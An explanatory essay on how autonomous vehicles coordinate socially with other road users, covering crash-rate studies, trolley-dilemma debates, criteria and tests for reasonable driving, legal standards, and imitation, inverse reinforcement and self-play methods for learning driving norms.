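Brown and his colleagues have looked for such misunderstandings in recordings of real traffic. In *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), he and the geographer Eric Laurier used publicly available videos of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and Google's self-driving car to examine how people in and around the vehicles made sense of how the vehicles moved.

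A larger study, *The Halting Problem*, followed in 2023. Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen took 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos and, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), analysed it in depth. The videos showed Waymo's vehicles as well as Teslas running software that the company calls Full Self-Driving, which at the time required a supervising driver. The researchers also drew on their experience of designing self-driving cars at Nissan, as The Conversation's *Driverless cars* explains.

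Brown and his colleagues focused on yielding and found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the vehicles didn't yield to people who expected them to, and sometimes they didn't go when someone yielded to them. In the two-driver game, the first failure risks the payoff of −20, and the second produces the payoff of 0 because both parties wait. The vehicles also tended to stop in the middle of the road when their software detected a problem, which gave the study its name.

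This method is good for explaining how a misunderstanding unfolds, because a viewer can see what each party did and what the other did next. It can't establish how common misunderstandings are, because people upload videos of drives they find interesting, and 70 such videos are not a representative sample. The study also combined two very different products, and the footage is now more than three years old. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Brown as still holding that computers struggle with this kind of interaction, but that is his judgement rather than a new measurement.

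### Who runs into whom

Crash records are a rougher test but cover far more cases. Drivers following another car assume it won't brake hard for no visible reason. If AVs often braked this way, other cars should rear-end them unusually often.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an analysis of California crash reports from 2014 to 2017, which found that in most of the crashes another vehicle rear-ended the AV, usually when the AV was stopped or nearly stopped. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 AV crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. Five kinds of rear-end crash accounted for 191 of them, or 59%. The vehicle in front had stopped in 105 of those rear-end crashes and was slowing down in 35.

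If a car rarely hits anything itself, other drivers will cause most of its crashes. So a large share of rear-end crashes doesn't prove that AVs make them more likely.

Jang compared how often AVs strike and are struck in rear-end crashes, using federal reports on crashes from 2021 to 2024. Among crashes that passed a minimum severity, AVs hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash between two of them has one striking driver and one struck. Jang had good reason to take the roles from data on the points of contact. The AV was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes according to those data, but a language model that read the operators' own written accounts classified it that way in only seven of them.

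A low ratio could still mean either that the cars rarely hit others or that they are often hit. Telling which requires mileage, which Waymo publishes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used it to calculate crash rates per mile in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were also hit from behind 40% less often. These figures imply a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, at the top of the 0.077 to 0.150 range that Jang obtained using different definitions of a reportable crash. Both studies rely on the same federal reports, so the agreement is reassuring about the calculations but isn't independent evidence.

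The 40% figure is some evidence against the view that AVs constantly surprise the drivers behind them. Those drivers are ordinary humans whether or not the car ahead is an AV, so if AVs were as easy to follow as other cars, they should be hit from behind about as often. But several other things could have lowered the figure.

- **Slower roads.** Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that Waymo's cars were not using highways and that half of their crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers.
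- **Empty cars.** By Jang's count, 52% of driverless crashes involved an AV with no passengers. Nobody in an empty car can be hurt, so a bump from behind is less likely to be serious enough for a police report.
- **Small numbers.** The comparison rests on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

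The result is less flattering when compared with Waymo's overall crash rate, which was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Crashes from behind fell by much less. One would expect this if the software had removed most of its own errors but could do little about other people's. It would also fit a car that brakes somewhat more abruptly than people expect but benefits enough from driving on slower streets to mask the effect.

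Jang finds no sign of abrupt braking, because the AV was stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars hit from behind. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply is often still moving when the one behind hits it. The lower figure for AVs is therefore compatible with abrupt braking and may even be weak evidence of it. Records of how hard each AV braked in the seconds before impact would be a much better test.

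AVs do stand out in other kinds of crash. When two vehicles travelling the same way sideswiped each other, the AV was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of these AVs may have stopped where nobody expected a stopped car, as in Brown's videos. Others may have stopped to drop off a passenger. In other cases, the software may have detected the other vehicle drifting over and braked to reduce the impact, which would be good driving.

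### Is caution enough?

Sam Anthony, who has written with De Freitas, draws the strongest conclusion, that AVs not designed around the social nature of driving will never work correctly or safely. He co-founded Perceptive Automata, which sold software based on his doctoral research, and spent seven years trying to convince AV companies that "driving is fundamentally a social process". In Apperceptive's *On harm reduction*, written after Perceptive Automata closed, he says he failed to convince them.

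Anthony had a product to sell when he first made the argument, though he no longer does. The crash data now make his argument harder to defend. Waymo's cars have driven a very long way among human drivers, with fewer crashes per mile than humans have. A defender of cautious AVs can say that this is enough coordination, and that reducing injuries matters more than whether other people sometimes have to guess what the car is doing or whether it gives way more than it needs to.

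The reply is strong on safety, because "never safely" looks wrong as a prediction about Waymo unless its cars count as designed around social interaction. To some extent they do, since the company was already using slight movements of other cars to predict lane changes in 2015. Waymo's record therefore shows that whatever understanding the software has, combined with a good deal of caution, has been enough to keep crashes down on the streets where it operates, but not that an AV can ignore the social side of driving.

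It is harder to tell whether the cars work "correctly", because crash reports don't record the problems caused by caution, such as a driver stuck behind an AV that won't take its turn, or a pedestrian who waves it on twice and gives up. Brooks thought such people would come to resent AVs, and he pointed out that pedestrians in Central Square reward patient drivers by letting them through. They may stop doing this for a car that doesn't respond.

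Caution also works better while AVs are rare. If one vehicle in a hundred always waits, two such vehicles will meet in about one encounter in 10,000, and neither will go. If half of all vehicles always wait, this will happen in a quarter of encounters. Engineers can fix that case by having the two vehicles exchange messages and agree on an order, but a cyclist waiting at the same junction won't receive the messages and will have to work out from the vehicles' movements which one is about to go.

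## Common sense as a standard for driving, and how to test for it

Before a driver can apply a rule or follow a convention, she has to work out what is in front of the car, and people use a great deal of everyday knowledge to do that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has used the example of a snowman beside the road. A driver knows that a snowman can't move, so she doesn't slow down to let it cross. She also knows that somebody built it, probably children, and that they may still be playing behind it. And she knows that a snowman isn't meant to direct traffic, as a cone in the same spot would be.

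An AV that took the snowman for a pedestrian might brake for it. Engineers could prevent this needless braking by adding a category for snowmen, an approach similar to *AUTO-DISCERN*'s short list of commonsense rules. But the new category wouldn't make the car watch for the children, which could save a life.

The Next Web (2021) noted that much of people's core intuitive knowledge is unwritten and unconscious, which makes it hard to enter by hand. It described a four-year programme in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked for a system that would learn from experience what an 18-month-old knows. AI has changed a lot since then, and a current model that handles text and images could very probably explain why a snowman won't cross the road. But a correct explanation doesn't show that a car would drive accordingly, so testing an AV's common sense requires observing how it drives.

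### From crash dilemmas to ordinary driving

Much early research on AV ethics was instead about whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting somebody. The problem comes from Philippa Foot's case of a runaway trolley, whose driver can let it kill five workmen or steer it towards one. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, such as the death of a child or of an adult. According to *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, the experiment collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. As *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out, the experimenters acknowledged that their imaginary cars recognised every person and predicted every death with complete certainty.

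De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez criticized this approach in a 2019 preprint. The version published in 2020, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argues that such dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not guide engineering or policy.

One reason to agree is that when a car detected a dilemma, it would seldom be a real one. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2015) pointed out that automated systems sometimes detect objects that don't exist and miss others that do. Suppose a real dilemma arises once in 100 million miles, and the software wrongly reports one every million miles. Over 100 million miles it would report about 101 dilemmas, 100 of them false. A car that sacrificed somebody each time would do so needlessly 99% of the time.

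The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also argued, as Keeling (2019) summarises in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, that a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit can usually avoid the crash, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably can't choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs 0.8 seconds to swerve two metres sideways. At 10 metres per second, it needs about 6 metres to stop and 8 to swerve, so whenever it has room to swerve, it also has room to stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop but only 16 to swerve. It then has a choice only if the obstacle appears between 16 and 25 metres ahead, a distance it covers in less than half a second. Dilemmas are therefore possible on fast roads, but they require unlucky timing as well as people in both paths.

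Himmelreich recommended studying what he called mundane situations, such as left turns across traffic and crossings with a restricted view. These also raise moral questions. A driver who approaches a half-hidden crossing at 25 mph instead of 20 saves her passengers a second or two but puts anyone hidden from view at slightly greater risk. One driver's choice has little effect, but if 400,000 rides a week each pass ten such crossings, whoever chooses the speed does so for four million approaches a week.

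De Freitas and colleagues took a similar direction in 2021. They kept the diagnostic purpose of dilemmas, which is to learn about an agent from what it does in a test situation. But they wanted to change the situations substantially so that the results would be useful to engineers and regulators.

### What dilemmas are still good for

The philosopher Geoff Keeling thinks critics have mistaken the purpose of dilemmas. He grants, for the sake of argument, that no AV will ever face one, but he thinks a dilemma is still useful because it isolates a morally relevant feature of an action. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists understand real gases by isolating how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another, even though no real gas is ideal.

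Keeling applies this to a sentence in the 2019 preprint that calls avoiding harm "the main safety goal for any driver". Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An AV could accelerate into him, which would kill him but save the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the AV would have to hit him. Keeling presumes that the AV is allowed to brake instead, so there must be a moral difference between killing someone and failing to prevent a death.

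This is a good argument against a view that De Freitas and his co-authors may not hold, since a *main* safety goal needn't be the only thing that matters. Keeling's reply to another objection is more useful for ordinary driving. Critics say that real drivers face risks, whereas the outcomes in a dilemma are known. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest

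sum of (probability of each possible state of the world × value of the action's outcome in that state).

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a child is behind a parked car. Slowing down prevents any collision but causes a delay, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Keeping up speed causes no harm if no child is there and *L* units if there is. The car should slow down if 0.02 × *L* is greater than 1, so if *L* is above 50. Sensors and past data can supply the 2%, but setting *L* requires a judgement about what matters, and Keeling thinks dilemmas help people make it.

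Dilemmas that weigh one life against another probably help less than he suggests. They can show that killing differs from letting die, but not how many seconds of delay are worth accepting for a small reduction in risk, a question that comes up constantly in ordinary situations.

Keeling also concedes a decisive objection to programs that take dilemmas as inputs and calculate whom to hit, which is that they assume knowledge no car has and don't fit how engineers build AVs. He wants dilemmas to inform the people who decide a car's values during its design. His position is therefore closer to De Freitas's than their papers' titles suggest. Dilemmas may also be useful in testing, since a simulated unavoidable crash in the *Reasonable Crowd* data revealed that two learned models preferred hitting the pedestrian.

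### Six criteria and a parked van

De Freitas and colleagues proposed six criteria for an AV's behaviour: safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* gives the acronym as SPRUCE. In plain words, the criteria come to roughly this:

- **Safe:** the car doesn't injure people or expose them to risks that its journey can't justify.
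- **Predictable:** people nearby can tell what it will do next from its movements and from how it usually drives.
- **Reasonable:** a sensible person who knew the circumstances would accept what it did.
- **Uniform:** it does the same thing in situations that are alike in every way that matters.
- **Comfortable:** the ride neither jolts nor frightens the passengers.
- **Explainable:** somebody can give the reason for a manoeuvre in terms an ordinary person understands.

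Suppose a van has stopped in the only lane on the AV's side of a street, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. Many countries forbid crossing such a line, though British law lets drivers cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The AV can wait or cross the line to go round the van.

The car first has to work out why the van has stopped. If the hazard lights are on and a man is carrying parcels to a door, the van may be there for several minutes. If its brake lights are on and there is a red light ahead, it is the last vehicle in a queue, and going round it would be rude and dangerous. A perception system that reported only "van, stationary" would be correct in both cases but would leave out the reason the van has stopped, which the car needs to know. Suppose that the driver is delivering parcels.

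| | Wait behind the van | Go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Little risk, unless drivers behind start to overtake both vehicles | Some risk from oncoming cars and to anyone who steps out in front of the van |
| Predictable | Drivers behind may not know whether the AV is waiting or has broken down | Most drivers would expect it after a signal |
| Reasonable | For twenty seconds, but hardly for ten minutes | If the road is visibly clear |
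| Uniform | Easy to achieve: never cross a solid line | Hard, because it depends on the view, the traffic and the van |
| Comfortable | Smooth but tedious | Some swaying, and a view of oncoming traffic |
| Explainable | "The line was solid" | "The van was unloading and the road was clear" |

Waiting behind a delivery van is the easiest option to make uniform and to explain, but after a few minutes most people would think it the worse choice. A company that gave too much weight to uniformity and ease of explanation would therefore end up with cars that keep waiting.

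There is also a conflict within safety, because going round slowly increases the danger from oncoming cars but reduces the danger to the man with the parcels. Suppose the AV must drive 30 metres in the oncoming lane, and oncoming cars travel at 14 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the AV needs six seconds, in which an oncoming car covers 84 metres, so the AV needs at least 30 + 84 = 114 metres of clear road when it sets off, before any margin. At 3 metres per second, it needs ten seconds and 170 metres. But if the man steps out, an AV that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 2.4 metres from the lower speed, compared with 5 metres from the higher one.

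*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists considerations of this kind, including obeying traffic rules as a moral baseline, making as few manoeuvres as possible, leaving extra room where something blocks the view, and driving courteously enough to gain trust. The first two favour waiting behind the van. Leaving extra room affects how to go round it, and courtesy towards the drivers behind may be a reason to overtake.

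A careful human would probably wait a little, signal, edge out far enough to see past the van, and then go round slowly if the road was clear. This approach does fairly well on most of the criteria, though an oncoming driver who sees a car edging over a solid line can't be sure it will stop. It also makes uniformity hard for observers to judge. A passenger whose car went round one van but waited behind another may not have noticed that the second street had a bend.

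### Building and scoring the test

Testers have to choose the details of the van scenario before they can use it as a test. The Mcity (2020) track test, which is based on a list of 50 driving scenarios, has the same problem. A vehicle needs to take only the scenarios in its operational design domain, but each scenario should have several test cases, and testers have to decide which values to use. If the length of the van, the view ahead, the speed of oncoming traffic and the width of the road can each take only five values, the van scenario has 625 versions.

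*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the usual sources of test scenarios. Testers extract them from recorded driving, generate them from predefined rules, use machine learning to search for difficult cases, or disturb a simulation at random until something goes wrong. Some of these scenarios will be unfair because a crash is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) therefore distinguishes "potentially safe" scenarios, in which every vehicle has a safe way to act, from the rest. If testers use only potentially safe scenarios, any collision was avoidable and counts as evidence that some vehicle did something wrong.

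Scoring is harder because people have to judge whether a manoeuvre was reasonable, perhaps by comparing recordings of different drives, though software can measure clearance, speed and jolts. The scores shouldn't simply be averaged. If six criteria are each scored out of 10 and the pass mark is an average of 7, a car with 0 for safety and 9 for everything else averages 7.5 and passes. Safety needs its own minimum score, and reasonableness arguably does too.

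Scoring uniformity requires comparing drives, so testers could use pairs of scenarios. In some pairs, only an irrelevant detail would change, such as the colour of the van, and the car should do the same thing both times. In others, one important fact would change, such as whether the van is unloading or waiting at a red light, and the car should do something different.

Such pairs also help with the deeper problem that a car can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A car that always goes round stationary vans would pass every scenario with a parked van but fail when the van was queuing in traffic. Similarly, a child in a snowman costume would expose a car that passes the snowman scenario by ignoring anything that looks like a snowman.

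A simpler proposal, published in Scientific American, is to give human drivers and AVs the same scenarios and certify any AV that does at least as well as the humans over many trials. As with the ordinary driving test, equal scores don't imply equal ability, and a company may have trained its software on very similar scenarios. Detecting rare failures also takes a great many trials. A car that fails once in 100 attempts on average has about a 5% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. If it fails once in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

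Defenders of testing can reply that examiners also have to infer a human candidate's understanding from behaviour. That is fair, and it suggests keeping the scenarios secret, replacing them often and continuing to test after launch. A good result would then be evidence of common sense, though weaker than the same result from a person.

### Practical wisdom at the wheel

In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, the philosophers Toni Gibea and Radu Uszkai identify the missing ability as what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom. It is the ability to work out the right thing to do in particular circumstances, and people acquire it through experience. Gibea and Uszkai distinguish good drivers, who are skilled and obey the rules because the rules benefit everyone, from wise drivers, who can also cope when the rules don't settle what to do.

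Gibea and Uszkai's main example is a road in Bucharest where a long queue forms for a right turn. The road widens just before the turn, and drivers from the neighbouring lane cut into the new turning lane. Some drivers in the queue regard this as cheating and block them, although no rule gives either side priority. After several years, the authorities put up a barrier that keeps the queue in its lane and lets the others merge freely, which made the apparent queue-jumping official. Drivers who had stayed in the queue out of consideration had misjudged what would help the traffic. Gibea and Uszkai add that the barrier may stop working if traffic patterns change, because the drivers from the neighbouring lane also take up space meant for cars going straight on.

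Wise driving also varies from place to place. They say that drivers from Bucharest need to react quickly at home when a light turns green, but should drive less aggressively when visiting Thessaloniki, because many people there ride mopeds and scooters.

Gibea and Uszkai don't think an AV can have practical wisdom in the full sense, because it can't deliberate morally or act for the right reasons. They propose a "functional" version, in which the car does what a wise local driver would do. Testers should care about this difference. If a person gives way because she sees that someone is vulnerable, she can be expected to do so in unfamiliar situations too. There is less reason to expect this of a car that reproduces the same behaviour. The proposal also lacks a way to identify wise drivers. Gibea and Uszkai sensibly want pedestrians, cyclists and others to help decide, but the standard then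 depends on an agreement nobody has reached yet.

### Careful, competent and reasonable drivers

The six criteria use words like "reasonable". Courts have used such words for a long time, and lawmakers are now applying them to AVs, although critics can similarly object that they are too vague for engineers to build to or for testers to mark consistently.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The wording resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. In its *Automated Vehicles* consultation, the UK government asked the public for views on a draft of the principles. Officials will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle for public roads. They appear still to be in draft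 in late 2026, so Parliament has set the standard, but nobody can yet say exactly how a company would show that its vehicles meet it.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver. Suppose that careful drivers do 90% of all driving and crash once per million miles, while drunk, tired and distracted drivers do the rest and crash ten times per million miles. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. An AV with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash about a fifth less often than average but 50% more often than a careful driver. The safety charity RoSPA warned in its response to the government that overall comparisons can hide such differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The IIHS found that Waymo's fleet had 68% fewer crashes than average. With the invented figures above, that reduction would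 mean about 0.6 crashes per million miles, which would also meet the careful driver standard.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains a more precise version of this standard, a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared) over 0.6 seconds. If the other vehicle is 20 km/h slower, the model driver gets about 6.4 metres closer to it before braking and 3.6 metres closer while braking, and so avoids a crash if the initial gap is at least 10 metres. The regulation uses such calculations to separate the collisions a system must prevent from those it may be unable to prevent.

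This answers the complaint about vagueness but defines competence very narrowly. The model driver brakes well, but the model doesn't include judging whether to go round a van, or noticing that a driver who keeps glancing over his shoulder is probably about to cut in.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, keep the open-ended word and apply it case by case. If an AV does something that would be negligent in a human driver, they want its manufacturer to be liable as that driver would be, however good the fleet's record is. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives examples of safety failures that crash statistics miss, such as blocking fire engines and passing stopped school buses, which count as failures even when nobody gets hurt.

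Koopman and Widen's test covers more of common sense than a braking formula does, because a jury can consider anything a sensible driver would have noticed. But a jury reaches its verdict only after the event, and engineers need to know beforehand what to build. The two approaches work better together, with calculations for the situations that allow them and a judgement about reasonableness for the rest.

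### How people judge ordinary driving

If "reasonable" depends on what people accept, researchers should be able to find out what it means by asking them. Most studies have asked about unavoidable crashes, but *Goodness behind a wheel*, published in September 2026, reports two experiments on everyday traffic. The experiments varied the driver's character, whether she obeyed a traffic rule, and whether a minor collision followed. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat it.

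The researchers first recruited ethicists and kept 457 of the 796 who took part after removing incomplete or careless answers and suspected bots. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as animated clips. All rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the better version of each feature.

| | Text | Video | Both groups |
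|---|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | 1.06 | 3.72 | 2.39 |
| Rule obeyed instead of broken | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| No collision instead of a collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 1.05 |

The minus sign means that people who read the stories rated drivers *higher* for breaking the rule. The researchers did not expect this and have no firm explanation, though readers may have thought the offences trivial. The result matters for any plan to score AVs by public judgement, because people rated the same conduct better or worse depending on whether they read about it or watched it.

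In the other, more realistic experiment, 146 students watched five kinds of scene on a 360-degree screen. Good character had the largest effect on their personal ratings, raising them by 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rule and 0.73 for avoiding a collision.

The researchers also found that an ethicist's preferred moral theory made no detectable difference to how strongly the three features affected her ratings. They report this as evidence that ethicists with different theories tended to converge, which would be good news for anyone who wants a shared standard, but even two ethicists with the same theory could still disagree about a particular driver.

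None of the six criteria covers character, and an AV has none in the ordinary sense. The researchers suggest that people may read something like it into how a car accelerates, brakes and gives way at junctions, and that developers could design for this. They acknowledge that their experiments can't yet support such a design. Every driver in the scenes was human, and the signs of character were strong. In the two stories used in both experiments, the drivers of bad character were an abusive parent and a man who was violent to animals. The large effect of character may not apply to a car that just pulls away a little too sharply.

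## Learning driving norms from human behaviour

Few driving lessons cover how long to wait behind a delivery van or how early to slow for someone at the kerb. People learn these things by driving among others. Engineers can teach an AV similar habits by training it to copy recorded drivers, by inferring from the recordings what those drivers cared about, or by having simulated cars practise together until they can share a road. Each method can produce norms that nobody wrote down, but these sometimes differ from the norms of the people the car will meet.

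### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning means training a driving system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers cut the recordings into examples that pair a scene with the driver's next action. A neural network computes a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts its parameters to increase

sum over all examples of log(probability the network gave to what the driver did).

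If drivers let another car in at 90 out of 100 similar merges, this sum is highest when the network gives yielding a probability of 90%. The network has then learned a norm of letting people in without a rule about merging.

Using probabilities also helps when drivers handle the same situation differently. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to output the average path would steer straight into the obstacle, whereas one that outputs probabilities can pick either side.

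A serious weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors compound. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second points one degree too far to the right. After three seconds, it is half a metre off course. Human drivers rarely drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the network's next action is likely to be worse than its last.

Suppose the network makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 familiar scenes and, in the worst case, never recovers from it. In 100 decisions, it will make about 4.9 bad ones on average, compared with 0.1 if it always recovered immediately. In 200 decisions, the average rises to 18.8, nearly four times as many. Real cars usually do recover from small errors, but the network needs examples or some other source to learn how.

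In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo engineers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The network took in a picture of the scene from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, and produced a path for the next two seconds. The engineers concluded that pure imitation was not enough, even with 30 million examples and separate software to handle perception and control.

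A network can copy an action without learning the reason for it. The network's input included the car's own recent path. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When such a network drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start slowing, so the car never stops at the sign. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

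To teach its model to recover from errors, ChauffeurNet took recorded drives, shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth path back. It also added penalties for overlapping with other objects or leaving the road. In a random half of the examples, it switched off imitation so that only the penalties and related training signals counted.

They then compared versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each test. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the full version recovered in all 20 variations and the pure imitator in none. When a parked car partly blocked the way, the full version hit it in 10% of cases, while all the other versions hit it about half the time. The pure imitator also sometimes got stuck behind it. However, the full version was too aggressive in two of the tests with a slow car ahead.

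On 10,000 recorded scenes, the pure imitator's predicted paths were closer to the human's than the full version's were, although it was by far the worse driver. Benchmarks that compare predicted paths with recordings can therefore mislead. This comparison, known as open-loop testing, never makes the network deal with the consequences of its own errors, as closed-loop testing does by letting the network's output move the car.

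#### Adding rewards

The penalties in *ChauffeurNet* were a step towards reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two methods, again at Waymo and Google. Their network maximised

expected reward + *λ* × (log-probability of the recorded drivers' actions),

where *λ* sets the weight of imitation. The reward was deliberately crude. It only penalised coming within a metre of another object or the edge of the road, and the team relied on imitation for everything else that makes driving look normal.

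The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table gives results for networks trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Method | Failures, most difficult 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
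|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the most difficult scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. This fits the idea that imitation works where data is plentiful, and that an explicit reward helps where it is scarce. But across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did at least as well. The combined network also drove 12% less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

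The simulation may also have been unfair to the combined network, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of a sample of 40 failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car the network was driving after that car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 out of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

### Working out what drivers value

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns it. The inferred reward should carry over better to new situations, because a car that has learned that drivers dislike making others brake can apply this on an unfamiliar road.

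Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for motorists on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They assumed that a driver imagines several possible trajectories, scores each and usually picks a good one. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of features such as speed, harsh acceleration, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how much braking it forces on others. The probability that a driver chooses a trajectory is then

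e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the trajectories considered).

The computer starts with random weights and generates alternative trajectories for each recorded scene. It compares the features of the trajectories that score highly under its weights with those of the trajectory the driver took. If the high-scoring trajectories make others brake more than the driver did, it makes the weight on braking more negative. It repeats the comparison and adjustment until the features roughly match.

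Suppose a driver can stay in her lane, with a speed feature of 0.4, or change lanes, which raises the speed feature to 0.6 but makes another car brake, with a braking feature of 0.5. She stays in her lane in 80% of such scenes. If the weight on speed is 2, the weight on making others brake must be about −3.6 to produce that percentage. This second weight measures her courtesy, and it is inferred from her choices rather than set by an engineer.

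In the same example, a driver who didn't care about speed but had a weight of −2.8 on making others brake would stay in her lane equally often. Only scenes that vary the two features separately can distinguish these drivers. Huang and colleagues divided each vehicle's passage into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 to find the weights and 15 for testing. Separate weights for each driver predicted behaviour better than one set for everybody. This is a reason not to speak of a single human norm, even for one stretch of motorway in one rush hour.

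The researchers still shaped much of the result. They chose the features, so the method couldn't discover that drivers care about something missing from the list, such as a wobbling cyclist. They also set the collision weight by hand, at −10, because the model was less accurate when it learned the weight. Recordings of people who almost never crash provide little evidence of how much they would mind crashing. The method also assumes that drivers prefer whatever they usually do, so it would interpret habitual tailgating as a sign that the driver doesn't mind a small gap.

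### Conventions among simulated drivers

In self-play, a driving policy learns by driving among copies of itself in a simulator, so it needs no recorded driving. Engineers reward each copy for reaching its destination and penalise it for crashing. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic does too, which makes the practice more demanding. Self-play has also produced superhuman chess and Go programs.

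Chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If a program's self-play has fully converged in such a game, no opponent can exploit it, however strange its style. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a 2025 paper, notes that most of self-play's successes are in zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably not one. Drivers gain by coordinating with each other, and there is often more than one way to do it.

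In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) put ten simulated cars on a small grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another car. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Both conventions worked well, but a car from a left-driving group earned much less reward in a right-driving one, because its training included no information about which side the other group used.

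To fix this, they added a few observations of the group the car was going to join, and rewarded the policy during self-play for matching them. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten cars, were enough to guide training to the correct convention. Imitation alone couldn't produce a competent driver from so little data. So few were enough because the cars learned to drive through self-play, and the observations only had to settle which side to drive on. If drivers keep to the usual side 90% of the time and both conventions start out equally likely, seeing a car on the right twice makes right-hand driving 81 times as likely as left-hand driving.

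In another of their games, two players could each collect a small reward alone or hunt together for a larger one, but the hunt failed if only one turned up. Players trained only by self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, because hunting isn't worthwhile while one's partner is still bad at it. When training included observations of players who did hunt together, the trained players often learned to do the same. A car trained only against itself may similarly settle on excessive caution when a more trusting arrangement would be better for everyone.

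Real traffic is harder than the setting Lerer and Peysakhovich studied. They assumed that the group already follows one stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it, but a driver can gain by not taking turns at a merge. Roads also have many conventions, and observing which side people drive on won't reveal what a flash of the headlights means.

#### Self-play at scale

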